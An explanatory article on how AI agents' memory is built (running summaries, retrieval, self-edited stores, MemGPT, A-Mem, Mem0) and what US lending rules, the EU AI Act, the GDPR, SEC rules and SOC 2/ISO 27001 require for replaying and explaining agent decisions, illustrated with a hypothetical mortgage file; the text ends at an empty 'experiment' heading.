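# Stateful memory in AI agents and the audit requirements of regulated enterprises

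## How an agent's memory works

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading their results. *Stateless Decision Memory for Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) lists underwriting, claims adjudication, clinical review and tax examination among the regulated jobs such agents do. Each document, message, tool result or other item that the agent receives or produces during a case is an event. The loan and claims files in Srinivasan's tests contain 82 to 96 events each. To make a decision, the agent needs some record of the earlier events, and that record is its memory.

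In many designs this memory is mutable, meaning that the model edits, merges or deletes stored notes as new information arrives during the case. Earlier versions are lost unless someone saves them. This is a problem for banks and insurers, which may have to show long afterwards how they reached a decision. Srinivasan argues that mutable memory violates the requirements of regulated firms "by construction". But Salesforce and Microsoft, which sell software to many such firms, design for mutable memory and put controls around it.

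### The model keeps nothing between calls

Training fixes a language model's parameters, and answering a request does not change them. When the request ends, the model retains nothing of what it read or wrote. A developer who wants the second answer to take account of the first exchange has to send that exchange again with the new question. Anthropic states in its developer guide *Using the Messages API* that "you always send the full conversational history". OpenAI likewise describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless".

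Both companies will also store the conversation for the developer, through a service separate from the model itself. OpenAI's service feeds the stored turns back into the model and bills for all the earlier input tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) each time. It saves a response for 30 days by default, but conversation objects have no such limit. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes the thread within an hour of its last use. These periods suit a chat, but Srinivasan imagines a regulator asking about a refused loan six months later. By then the firm would need either OpenAI's longer-lived objects or its own records.

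Software supplies an agent's memory, and a developer can choose to supply none. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build episodic agents, which take a task, finish it and reset. To check an episodic agent, it is enough to confirm that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. That check is too narrow once records persist, because a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence if the search ranks it higher.

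### Four ways to supply it

The simplest method is to send the full transcript with every request. Its limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request, including output. This limit is less pressing than it was. Srinivasan's cases run to about 27,000 characters, and he puts the ceiling of current Anthropic models at roughly a million tokens, so a single case file fits easily. Longer histories may not fit, and cost rises and quality falls well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that "response quality degrades as a conversation grows". Du's survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), adds that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

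Retrieval gives the model only a selection of the stored text. Software cuts documents or past messages into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question comes in, the software fetches the closest passages and adds them to the model's input. The stored passages don't change, but the selection does, and similarity is an imperfect guide to which passages the model needs. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share few words with the question.

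A running summary is a single text that the model rewrites after every event, usually within a memory budget, which is the maximum length of the memory that the deciding model reads. Current products use a similar but coarser method, compaction, which rewrites only when the conversation has grown long. Anthropic's version replaces the older turns with a summary that Claude writes. OpenAI's carries the earlier state forward in an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", which is a problem for auditors. Du illustrates the typical failure, summarization drift, with an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its history of 350 turns has been compressed at least three times. Rare details tend to vanish by the third compression, including instructions from the first day such as "never call the production database directly".

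Finally, the model can edit its own memory store. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files and commands to create, insert, replace, rename and delete. Claude requests an operation and the developer's application carries it out. In one of Anthropic's examples, the line "Favorite color: blue" becomes "Favorite color: green", and no trace of blue remains in the file. Salesforce's enterprise memory uses structured records instead of free text. Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, describe a pipeline that adds, updates, deletes or disregards each candidate memory. They moved away from prompt text partly because it is hard to inspect what an agent knows, or control who has access to it, when memory exists only as passing text in a prompt.

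These methods mix freely, and Du finds hybrids to be the norm in production.

### The update rule

Srinivasan writes the common form of memories that change as

m_k = U(m_(k-1), e_k)

Here e_k is the k-th event, m_(k-1) is the memory before that event arrived, and m_k is the memory afterwards. U is the rule that combines them, usually a model call with an instruction to revise the notes in the light of the new document. One application of U is an update step. For a case with three events, starting from an empty memory m_0, the rule unfolds into

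m_3 = U(U(U(m_0, e_1), e_2), e_3)

The deciding model reads only m_3. It has no access to the first document, only to what the first call wrote about it, as rewritten by the second and third calls. The memory at decision time therefore depends on every model call in the chain. For a running summary over one of Srinivasan's files, that is 82 to 96 calls.

If a call drops a detail from the memory, the detail comes back only if a new event repeats it or the software kept the raw events elsewhere. If a call gives a different output when rerun on the same input, which is called nondeterminism, every later call starts from a different text. The difference may disappear after a step or two, or it may affect the agent's decision.

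The chain of model calls arises because U contains a model. If U instead appended each new event to a list, m_3 would be e_1, e_2, e_3 in order of arrival. This is the full transcript, and it depends only on the events. Compaction falls between these two cases. It follows the same rule, but each step takes in a large batch of events, so a long case may go through a handful of rewrites instead of ninety.

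Besides the old memory and the new input, Du's version of the rule, U, takes the agent's own action, feedback from its surroundings and any reward signal. The action matters most here because memory shapes what the agent does, which in turn shapes its memory. An underwriting agent whose notes treat the income figure as settled may never ask the employer to confirm it, so no confirming letter enters the sequence of events. Srinivasan's formula takes that sequence as given, but in a live case an early memory update can change which events occur later.

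### Three designs

MemGPT manages the context window as an operating system manages a computer's working memory, by moving information in and out of limited space. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) divides what the model sees into fixed instructions, a "working context" of key facts and a queue of recent messages. The model edits the working context through function calls. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs. When the window is full, the software evicts a batch of messages and combines them with the old summary to produce a new one, which is the update rule applied to batches. The evicted messages stay in a searchable database indefinitely. When Packer and colleagues asked questions about earlier chat sessions, GPT-4 with only a lossy summary answered 32.1% correctly, against 92.5% with MemGPT.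 Much of that gap is presumably due to the database of original messages, since the summary-only model could not look anything up. MemGPT has since become Letta. According to *Context Cartography* (2026), Letta uses background processes to reorganise stored memory periodically and tracks persistent state with a version-control system of the kind programmers use for code.

A-Mem is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping many small, linked notes. In the design described in *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), each note holds the original text of an interaction, its time, and keywords, tags and a description that the model generates. When a new note is added, the software uses embeddings to find the most similar existing notes, and the model selects which of them to link to it. The model may also revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of these existing notes in light of the new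 one, and each revised note replaces the old version. *A-MEM* does not list the original text among the fields to be revised, so an old note keeps its wording while the keywords, tags and description around it change, which affects how the agent later interprets the note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code makes two model calls for each memory event, one to write the new note and one to handle both links and revisions.

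Mem0 stores short facts. In the original version, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), one model pass extracts candidate facts from the latest pair of messages. The software then looks up the stored facts most similar to each candidate (ten in the paper's experiments), and a second pass chooses an operation: ADD a new fact, UPDATE an existing one, DELETE one that the new information contradicts, or NOOP, which changes nothing. A variant that stores facts as a graph marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

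Mem0 stopped updating and deleting stored memories in April 2026. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) acknowledges that overwrites "sometimes erased key information from the original fact". The new version makes one model call, which only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay on record and the search step has to find the right one. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide therefore tells customers to expect their memory counts to keep growing. Mem0 reports that its score on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5. The same release also overhauled the search, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from keeping old facts.

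Other researchers have tried to let the model edit its memory while keeping the originals. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) proposes SOMEM, a design in which the model freely revises documents on each topic, and those documents refer back to source records that never change.

### A mortgage file

In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent is processing a mortgage application. Event 4 is the application form, which gives a monthly income of $7,200. Event 31 is a letter from the employer correcting this to $6,900. The applicant's monthly debts are $3,000, and the lender refuses any loan where debts exceed 43% of income.

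| Income in memory | Debts ÷ income | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $7,200 (event 4) | 41.7% | Approve |
| $6,900 (event 31) | 43.5% | Refuse |

The decision changes at an income of about $6,977, and the original and corrected figures fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Any model will get the arithmetic right, so the decision depends on which figure the memory kept.

A full transcript contains both figures, and the deciding model has to recognize that the letter supersedes the form. Retrieval might return the form and miss the letter, for example because the letter uses the term "base salary" and the query uses "monthly income". A running summary probably holds one figure. If the update step at event 31 worked correctly, that figure is $6,900, perhaps with no sign of the earlier one. If the step failed to connect the letter with the earlier entry, the summary still holds $7,200. If space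 is short, the summary might even say "about $7,000", which gives 42.9% and an approval based on a number that appears in no document. In a store the model edits, the result depends on one operation. The 2025 version of Mem0 could correctly choose UPDATE or wrongly choose NOOP, while the 2026 version would be expected to keep both figures and leave the choice to the search and the deciding model.

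Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* gives a similar example from project planning. An agent stores a remark that a project is due on December 15. The official deadline then moves to November 18, but a week later the agent still answers December 15. Microsoft recommends looking up such dates in the system of record each time and using memory for things like a user's preferred format. That works where a system of record exists. In the mortgage file, however, the correction is a letter, and unless someone has entered it in another system, the agent can find it only in its own record of the case.

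Du offers a useful standard for all these memories, borrowed from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A memory should be a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning a summary that keeps everything the choice of action depends on. Two numbers are sufficient for the ratio, but they are far from enough to show someone who asks six months later where the $6,900 came from.

### Four properties

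Because of that later question, Srinivasan wants memory to do more than support correct decisions. He names four properties and ties them to the work of auditors and regulators.

Replay is the ability to reproduce, from saved records, the agent's memory and decision as they stood at the time. A firm can use playback, which serves the model's stored responses, or re-execution, which runs the model again on the same inputs. Suppose the mortgage summary mistakenly contained $7,200 on the day. Playback reproduces that mistake, so it establishes what the agent did, but it requires the firm to have saved every response. Re-execution may produce $6,900 instead, because the update step at event 31 happened to work correctly the second time. It tests whether the agent would do the same again, and it requires the same version of the model to still be available.

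The reasons for a decision are traceable when each statement in the explanation can be followed back to the events that support it. In the mortgage case, the figure "43.5%" should lead back to the employer's letter and to whatever document listed the debts. Tracing depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of stored information came from, when, and how it was transformed.

A tenant is a customer whose data must be kept separate from that of others using the same system. Tenant isolation means that the decision on a tenant's case depends only on that tenant's events, so another applicant's $7,200 cannot end up in this applicant's file.

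Scaling out means handling more work by adding machines. This is easiest with a stateless service, in which any machine can handle any request because no machine holds information that the next request needs. Earlier, "stateless" described the model, which retains nothing between calls, but here it describes the machines that run the agent. In a stateless service, one machine can process the application form, and another can process the employer's letter and still have everything it needs to connect the two.

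## What regulators and auditors require

Lawmakers and supervisors usually ask for narrower things than the four properties as Srinivasan defines them, such as a truthful reason for a refusal or a file kept for 25 months. Some of these duties already bind lenders, and others begin in December 2027. Several documents that compliance departments treat as rules are unenforceable guidance.

Memory design depends most on whether a regulatory text requires a record, which playback can supply, or a re-run, which needs a model that behaves the same way both times.

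### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in US lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules in Regulation B. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the wording reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a written refusal must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days.

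The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, though the CFPB doubts that listing more than four would help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

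In the mortgage file, the notice would therefore have to name only the debt-to-income ratio, not 43.5%, $6,900 or the employer's letter. If the letter had confirmed the original $7,200 and a faulty update step had written $6,900, the lender would refuse a loan that it should have granted. Its notice would arguably still be accurate, because the agent did consider the ratio. The notice is a weak guarantee of traceable reasons, because the applicant would learn which factor to dispute but not where the error lay.

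It does rule out reasons composed after the decision. An agent asked in March why it refused a loan in January will write a plausible answer from whatever memory it has in March. The lender can't show that the agent actually considered the factors in that answer unless the lender recorded them when the agent made the decision.

Under the commentary, a lender that uses a credit scoring system must take its reasons from the factors scored, and one that uses a "judgmental" system must take them from the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" reviewed. Regulation B defines a judgmental system as any method other than a statistically sound scoring system. That probably includes an agent that reads a file and forms a view, although the commentary was plainly written with a human reader in mind. Many lenders will combine a scorecard with an agent. They must then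 give reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score fell into a gray band and the agent rejected the application. A lender that refuses automatically on one ground, as with the 43% limit, must disclose that ground.

Lost documents can cause a clearer breach. A lender may refuse an application as incomplete if it lacks the information to decide. But if the employer's letter arrived and the agent refused the application for lack of proof of income because its running summary had dropped the letter, the stated reason would be false.

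### What a lender must keep

Under Regulation B, the CFPB also requires a lender to keep the application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, or 12 months for most business credit. The lender must keep the notice, the statement of reasons, and other recorded information it used to evaluate the application for the same period. If the applicant withdraws, the lender sends no notice, and the CFPB's *Interp 12* starts the 25 months on the date of the application. An investigation or enforcement action extends the period, according to a retention table in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. A prudent lender may keep files longer because an applicant has five years to sue under the Act.

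An agent's memory appears to count as recorded information used in evaluating an application, because the deciding model reads it and bases its decision on it. This is an inference, since the rule predates such agents. If the memory is a running summary updated after each of 82 events in a file, the lender should on this reading keep the 82nd version, which the deciding model saw. It is less clear whether the lender should also keep the 81 earlier versions, since the deciding model never read them but each one shaped the next.

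Under the CFPB's commentary on computerised decisions, a lender that enters items from an application into a system, and decides mechanically from those items alone, can comply by keeping the items. It "is not required to store the complete written application". This works for a scorecard, because the same inputs always give the same score and anyone can recompute it. It works less well for an agent with a running summary, because the lender could keep all 82 events and still be unable to say what the model read when it made the decision.

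Regulation B requires the lender to keep a record, which probably has to include the agent's memory at the moment of decision. It doesn't require the lender to rerun anything. It also doesn't forbid the agent to rewrite its notes during the case, as long as the lender saves the version used for the decision.

### The 2026 amendments and the circulars

The CFPB amended Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and the changes took effect in July. The law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives, the CFPB's web page *12 CFR Part 1002*, and the summary of the final rule all list the same three changes. The CFPB removed liability for disparate impact (neutral policies with unequal effects), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programs for particular groups. It did not roll back the duties to send notices of refusal and retain records.

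Two earlier CFPB circulars addressed credit denials made by algorithms. In 2022, the agency said that lenders must give specific reasons for a denial, however complex their model is. In 2023, it warned them against choosing the closest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else. Lenders should check whether both circulars are still in effect before citing them, because the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025.

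The agency can withdraw a circular without changing the regulation it interprets, and the commentary already covers the main point. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason for denying credit, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The same rule applies when the reason is an unusual factor used by the lender's model.

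### Guidance for US banks

For fifteen years, US banks based their oversight of models on SR 11-7, a letter issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It advised banks to document each model in enough detail for an outsider to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it failed. This documentation described the model as a whole, so a bank could follow the advice fully and still have no record of why it refused a particular applicant.

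The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. In the mortgage file, SR 26-2 therefore doesn't cover the agent that reads the documents or the 43% test that decides the case. It would cover a conventional credit score if the agent consulted one.

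Even where the new guidance applies, it requires little. Its passage on documentation is two sentences on why adequate documentation helps. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the change as a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. A vendor that still cites SR 11-7 as the reason to buy replayable memory is relying on a superseded letter, and the replacement does not cover the vendor's product.

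The footnote that excludes these tools still directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices when choosing controls for them. Another footnote reserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies may also address the excluded tools later. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

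### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further in November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what earlier laws call artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC suggests matching the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. By that measure, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

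The fourteenth of the framework's sixteen components, "Documentation & Auditability", takes up less than a page. The OCC groups it with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under "Assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Such evidence can fall short of what is needed to examine an individual case. A bank might show that its agent's logging worked on 99.9% of days and still be unable to reconstruct one refusal.

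Other components relate more closely to the agent's memory. As summarized in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the data governance component covers lineage and retention, and it extends to data that the system creates through prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs. A running summary is a model output, so it is presumably included. Before deployment, a bank may also document which data an agent can reach and what actions it can take. The summary also lists nondeterminism, under model risk, as one reason to adapt the usual checks, and opacity, under compliance, as something that can make an outcome hard to explain.

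Nearly all of this describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster still advises banks to read it for the considerations that examiners may apply. That advice seems right, because an examiner can ask how the bank would reconstruct a decision. A bank with no answer will have a difficult examination, but it will not have broken a rule by failing to follow the framework.

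Federal scrutiny of banks' paperwork is also easing in general. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, new standards from the two agencies direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. A missing log would draw formal criticism only if it contributed to such a risk.

State supervisors may turn out to ask more questions. They oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published the questions examiners may ask about AI and the documents they may request (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

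Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC has done too little. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model denied someone credit. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already meets much of the first demand, because it requires national banks to give specific reasons regardless of the OCC's framework. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how little those reasons explain. A bank can name a factor without saying how it affected the decision, so an applicant told only "debt ratio" can't check the agent's work.

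Hardly any official text mentions agent memory by name. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, mentions it in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The company proposes an illustrative package of evidence for high-risk uses, which could include model versions, prompts, retrieval sources and "memory or state". This is close to what someone would need to reconstruct the mortgage decision. But the proposal is not binding, and the company has a commercial interest in such evidence.

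### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific about records. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that set prices for life and health insurance. The duties on such stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act defines an event as any relevant occurrence in the running system, including a malfunction, so events include much more than the documents and messages in a case file. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after sale and monitor it in use. They must also provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

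For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act sets minimum contents for logs: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for credit, so the provider of a lending agent must decide whether a suitable level of traceability includes each version of the memory. The provider could log every update step, or it could log only the time, the model version and the outcome, and argue that this suffices. That argument would be weak for an agent that keeps a running summary, because nobody could trace how the system worked if its main input no longer existed. It would be stronger for an agent that reads the full transcript, as long as the lender kept the documents.

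Article 19 of the Act requires the provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, who uses it. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The relevant authority, which for a bank's AI system is normally the bank's financial supervisor, can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

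The six-month minimum is much shorter than Regulation B's 25 months. The regulator in Srinivasan's hypothetical would arrive at about the time the six months end. OpenAI keeps its copies for 30 days by default, so a lender that used them as its only log would breach the six-month minimum unless it changed the arrangement.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of one of these high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

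The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

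The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court said it might be enough, for example, to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court rather than simply refuse, and that body then weighs the competing interests.

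This standard is more demanding than Regulation B's, which lets a US lender give "debt ratio" as the reason without further explanation. A European lender that decides automatically has to explain how the applicant's data led to the refusal, so it needs to know which data the agent used. If a running summary replaced the applicant's $7,200 with $6,900, "the procedure actually applied" includes the $6,900 that the agent read, even if the documents show $7,200. An explanation reconstructed from the documents alone could therefore describe a procedure that the agent didn't follow.

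The Court's suggestion to show how different data would have changed the decision also comes closer to calling for a re-run than anything in the American rules. In the mortgage example, the lender can calculate without a language model that it would have approved the loan at an income of about $6,977 or more. But if an agent weighed the whole file and had no fixed threshold, the lender could find the income needed for approval only by running the agent again on altered documents, and nondeterminism would make the answer less certain. The Court offered this as one possible way to explain a decision, so a lender that records its agent's reasons well enough can use another.

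Neither right comes with its own retention period. A person can ask for an explanation long after the decision, and the company can only explain it from the records it has kept. The GDPR also limits how long firms may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure, so a lender cannot simply store everything forever.

### Securities firms and records that change

Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, face far stricter record-keeping rules than lenders. *CCO Quick Reference*, a checklist that prepares compliance officers for questions about AI agents, summarises the retention rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and of FINRA, the industry's own regulator. According to the checklist, a firm must keep business communications for three years, readily accessible for the first two, and many of its core books and records for six. In one sample question,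 an examiner demands every exchange between an agent and a customer over the past six years.

These rules are also unusually precise about changes to records. For decades the SEC required firms to keep electronic records in a form that no one could overwrite or erase. A 2022 amendment to Rule 17a-4 lets firms instead use a system in which records can change, provided that they keep a complete, timestamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and the firm must be able to recreate the original record.

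That second option bears on Srinivasan's argument that mutable memory violates regulated firms' requirements "by construction". The SEC, whose record-keeping rules are among the strictest in finance, accepts records that change as long as the changes leave a trail. A bare memory file like the one in Anthropic's example, where green overwrote blue, would fail the SEC's test because it keeps no history. The same file would have a good chance of passing if the developer still allowed edits but had the software save each one with its time and author, so that anyone could recover blue.

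The rule covers only broker-dealers and the records on the SEC's list, so it does not govern a mortgage lender. It is unclear whether an agent's private notes are on that list. A message to a client clearly is, but a working summary that only the agent reads could be compared to either an internal memorandum or a clerk's scratch paper. Even where the rule applies, a trail of edits lets a firm recover the text of the memory but does not show why the model changed it.

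### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Srinivasan also claims that two private standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, put the four properties into practice. Banks often refuse to buy from software vendors that can't show these credentials. Neither standard is a law, so their force comes from contracts.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to include. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

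The criterion closest to a replay requirement falls under processing integrity and calls for a company to store its inputs, items in processing and outputs completely and accurately, according to its own specifications. An agent's memory between two events can reasonably be considered an item in processing. If a vendor includes this category and specifies that it saves every version of the memory, the accountant will check that it does. A vendor that leaves the category out, or specifies that it saves only final decisions, can get a clean report without being able to replay anything.

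ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that a company identifies its security risks, selects controls to address them and reviews the results. An annex lists 93 controls, including logging, access restrictions, protection of records and capacity management. A company may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. The certificate confirms that the company's management system meets the standard, so the auditor need not examine what an agent had in memory when it made a particular decision, such as refusing a loan.

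These standards only partly cover Srinivasan's four properties. The closest match is tenant isolation, because access controls are central to both. Even there, an auditor mostly checks who can reach which data, not whether one customer's facts influenced a model's decision about another. Whether the standards cover replay depends on what the company chooses to promise. They hardly address traceable reasons, since an accountant can confirm that a vendor processed the data as specified without checking whether the vendor's explanations are true. On scaling out, SOC 2's availability criteria call for a company to monitor capacity and be able to add more, but it can satisfy them by buying one larger machine, without making its service stateless.

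Srinivasan's claim is therefore too strong. The standards let a company have an outsider verify the four properties once it has committed to them. They don't create that commitment, so a bank that wants replay should put it in the contract instead of inferring it from a certificate.

### Where each property comes from

The law also gives some support to isolation. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and US financial privacy rules require firms to safeguard customer information. Neither calls for a separate memory for each customer. Regulation B supports isolation indirectly, because in a judgmental system the reasons for a refusal must relate to factors "in the applicant's record". A lender whose agent refused one applicant because of another's income would therefore have no lawful reason to give.

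Scaling out has the least to do with regulation, and the case for a stateless design is based on cost and convenience. Supervisors care whether a service survives a failure, and operational resilience is one of the OCC's sixteen components, but a bank can achieve it with either a stateless system or copies of a stateful one.

The table sets the four properties against the places from which a demand for them might come.

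| Property | Law | Supervision | Contract | Engineering need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Records, with no general duty to re-run: 25 months under Regulation B; at least six months for AI Act logs from December 2027; three or six years for many broker-dealer records | The OCC framework raises auditability but sets no expectations | SOC 2, if the company includes processing integrity and promises to save the memory | Finding faults and settling disputes |
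| Traceable reasons | The strongest legal basis: Regulation B, the GDPR as read in C-203/22, and Article 86 of the AI Act | Examiners may ask how a bank explains an outcome | Only if the parties write it in | Checking the agent's work |
| Tenant isolation | General duties to protect customer data; indirectly, Regulation B | Privacy and cybersecurity reviews | SOC 2 and ISO 27001, through controls on access | Keeping one customer's facts out of another's decision |
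| Scaling out | No specific duty | Interest in resilience, with no preferred design | Promises about availability and capacity | The main source: cost and ease of operation |

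## The case for building memory only at decision time

Regulators mostly ask for records, so a firm could keep any kind of agent memory and save whatever the rules require. Srinivasan accepts that this can work but considers it needlessly burdensome. If the memory changes 90 times during a case, the firm has 90 changes to save, explain and protect. On this view, it would be simpler for the agent to have no memory until it has to make a decision.

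### One model call instead of ninety

Suppose the mortgage file has 82 events and the agent keeps a running summary. To reproduce the memory behind the refusal by rerunning the agent, the lender must repeat all 82 model calls in order. To explain the $6,900 figure in the summary, an auditor must find the rewrite that introduced it and check that later rewrites didn't distort it. To keep other applicants' data out, engineers must scope all 82 rewrites correctly. If the software stores the raw events and a model writes the memory once, at the end, each of these jobs involves a single call.

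Reproduction suffers most from a long chain of calls. Suppose each call has a 99% chance of returning exactly the same text on a rerun, and no later call repairs a difference. A chain of 82 calls then has only about a 44% chance of matching.

Rewriting a summary after each event also means choosing which details to keep before it is clear which will matter. The summary written at event 4 may drop a detail that becomes important at event 31. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) makes a related argument that an agent with a long history can build context around a particular request only if it waits for that request instead of compressing the history in advance. The argument is weaker in lending, where the question from the start is whether to approve the loan, but it is stronger if the applicant later disputes a refusal over a detail that nobody had thought relevant.

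In the body of the paper, Srinivasan qualifies the phrase "by construction". Engineers can give each tenant separate storage, log every update and pin every intermediate call, Srinivasan grants, but each addition costs money and can introduce bugs. This makes the claim weaker but more plausible. A running summary lacks these properties by default, but a firm can pay to add them.

The paper's one formal result has the same weakness. It says that if the model always returns the same output for the same input, two projections of the same log are identical. Srinivasan adds that no analogous statement holds for stateful designs, but one does. With such a model, the same first event always gives the same m_1, the same m_1 and second event always give the same m_2, and so on to the end of the case. The designs differ in how many calls the firm has to keep consistent. This matters because commercial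 models do vary, and neither design reproduced its output exactly in the paper's ten-run replay test.

### Deterministic Projection Memory

Srinivasan proposes a design with two parts, an event log and a projection. As the case proceeds, the software numbers each event, including the agent's intermediate inferences, and appends it to the log. Nobody edits the log, and no model summarises it along the way.

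When the agent has to decide, the software makes one model call with three inputs:

M = π(E, T, B)

E is the full event log, T is the task, B is the memory budget in characters, and π is the projection that turns them into the memory M. The call that produces M runs at temperature zero, so the model picks its most likely next word instead of sampling. The model's instructions are to copy every dollar amount, date, identifier and policy limit exactly, to cite an event number for each claim, and to write "unknown" where the log doesn't supply a required field. The output always has sections for facts, reasoning and compliance notes, in that order. A second call then uses M to make the decision.

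For the mortgage file, the facts might include a monthly income of $6,900, citing event 31, and monthly debts of $3,000, citing the credit report. The reasoning would be that debts are 43.5% of income, above the 43% limit. The compliance notes would include the duty under Regulation B to give specific reasons. Someone who asks about the $6,900 six months later can go straight to event 31. The model writes the citations and may get one wrong, but the employer's letter is still in the log. If the projection had missed the letter and used $7,200, a reviewer could find the mistake by reading the file. With only a running summary, the reviewer might have nothing to check the figure against.

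The pattern comes from financial software, where engineers call it event sourcing. A bank stores deposits and withdrawals and computes the balance from them, so it can recompute the balance for any past date. Srinivasan credits this precedent. The analogy is imperfect because a bank computes the balance with code that gives the same answer every time, while an agent builds its memory with a language model, which may give different answers from the same records.

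The agent can still retrieve documents from a firm's wider library. If it looks up a lending policy, the software adds the retrieved passage to the log as another event. The agent does give up the ability to think by revising its own notes during a case, and Srinivasan says regulated firms should accept that trade-off.

Building memory only at decision time may involve a larger tradeoff than it appears to. Before its final decision, an underwriting agent makes many smaller ones, such as whether to ask the employer for a letter, and it needs some memory to make them. It could run a new projection each time, but then it would make more than one call per case. The experiment avoids this difficulty because it supplies every event in advance.

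### The experiment

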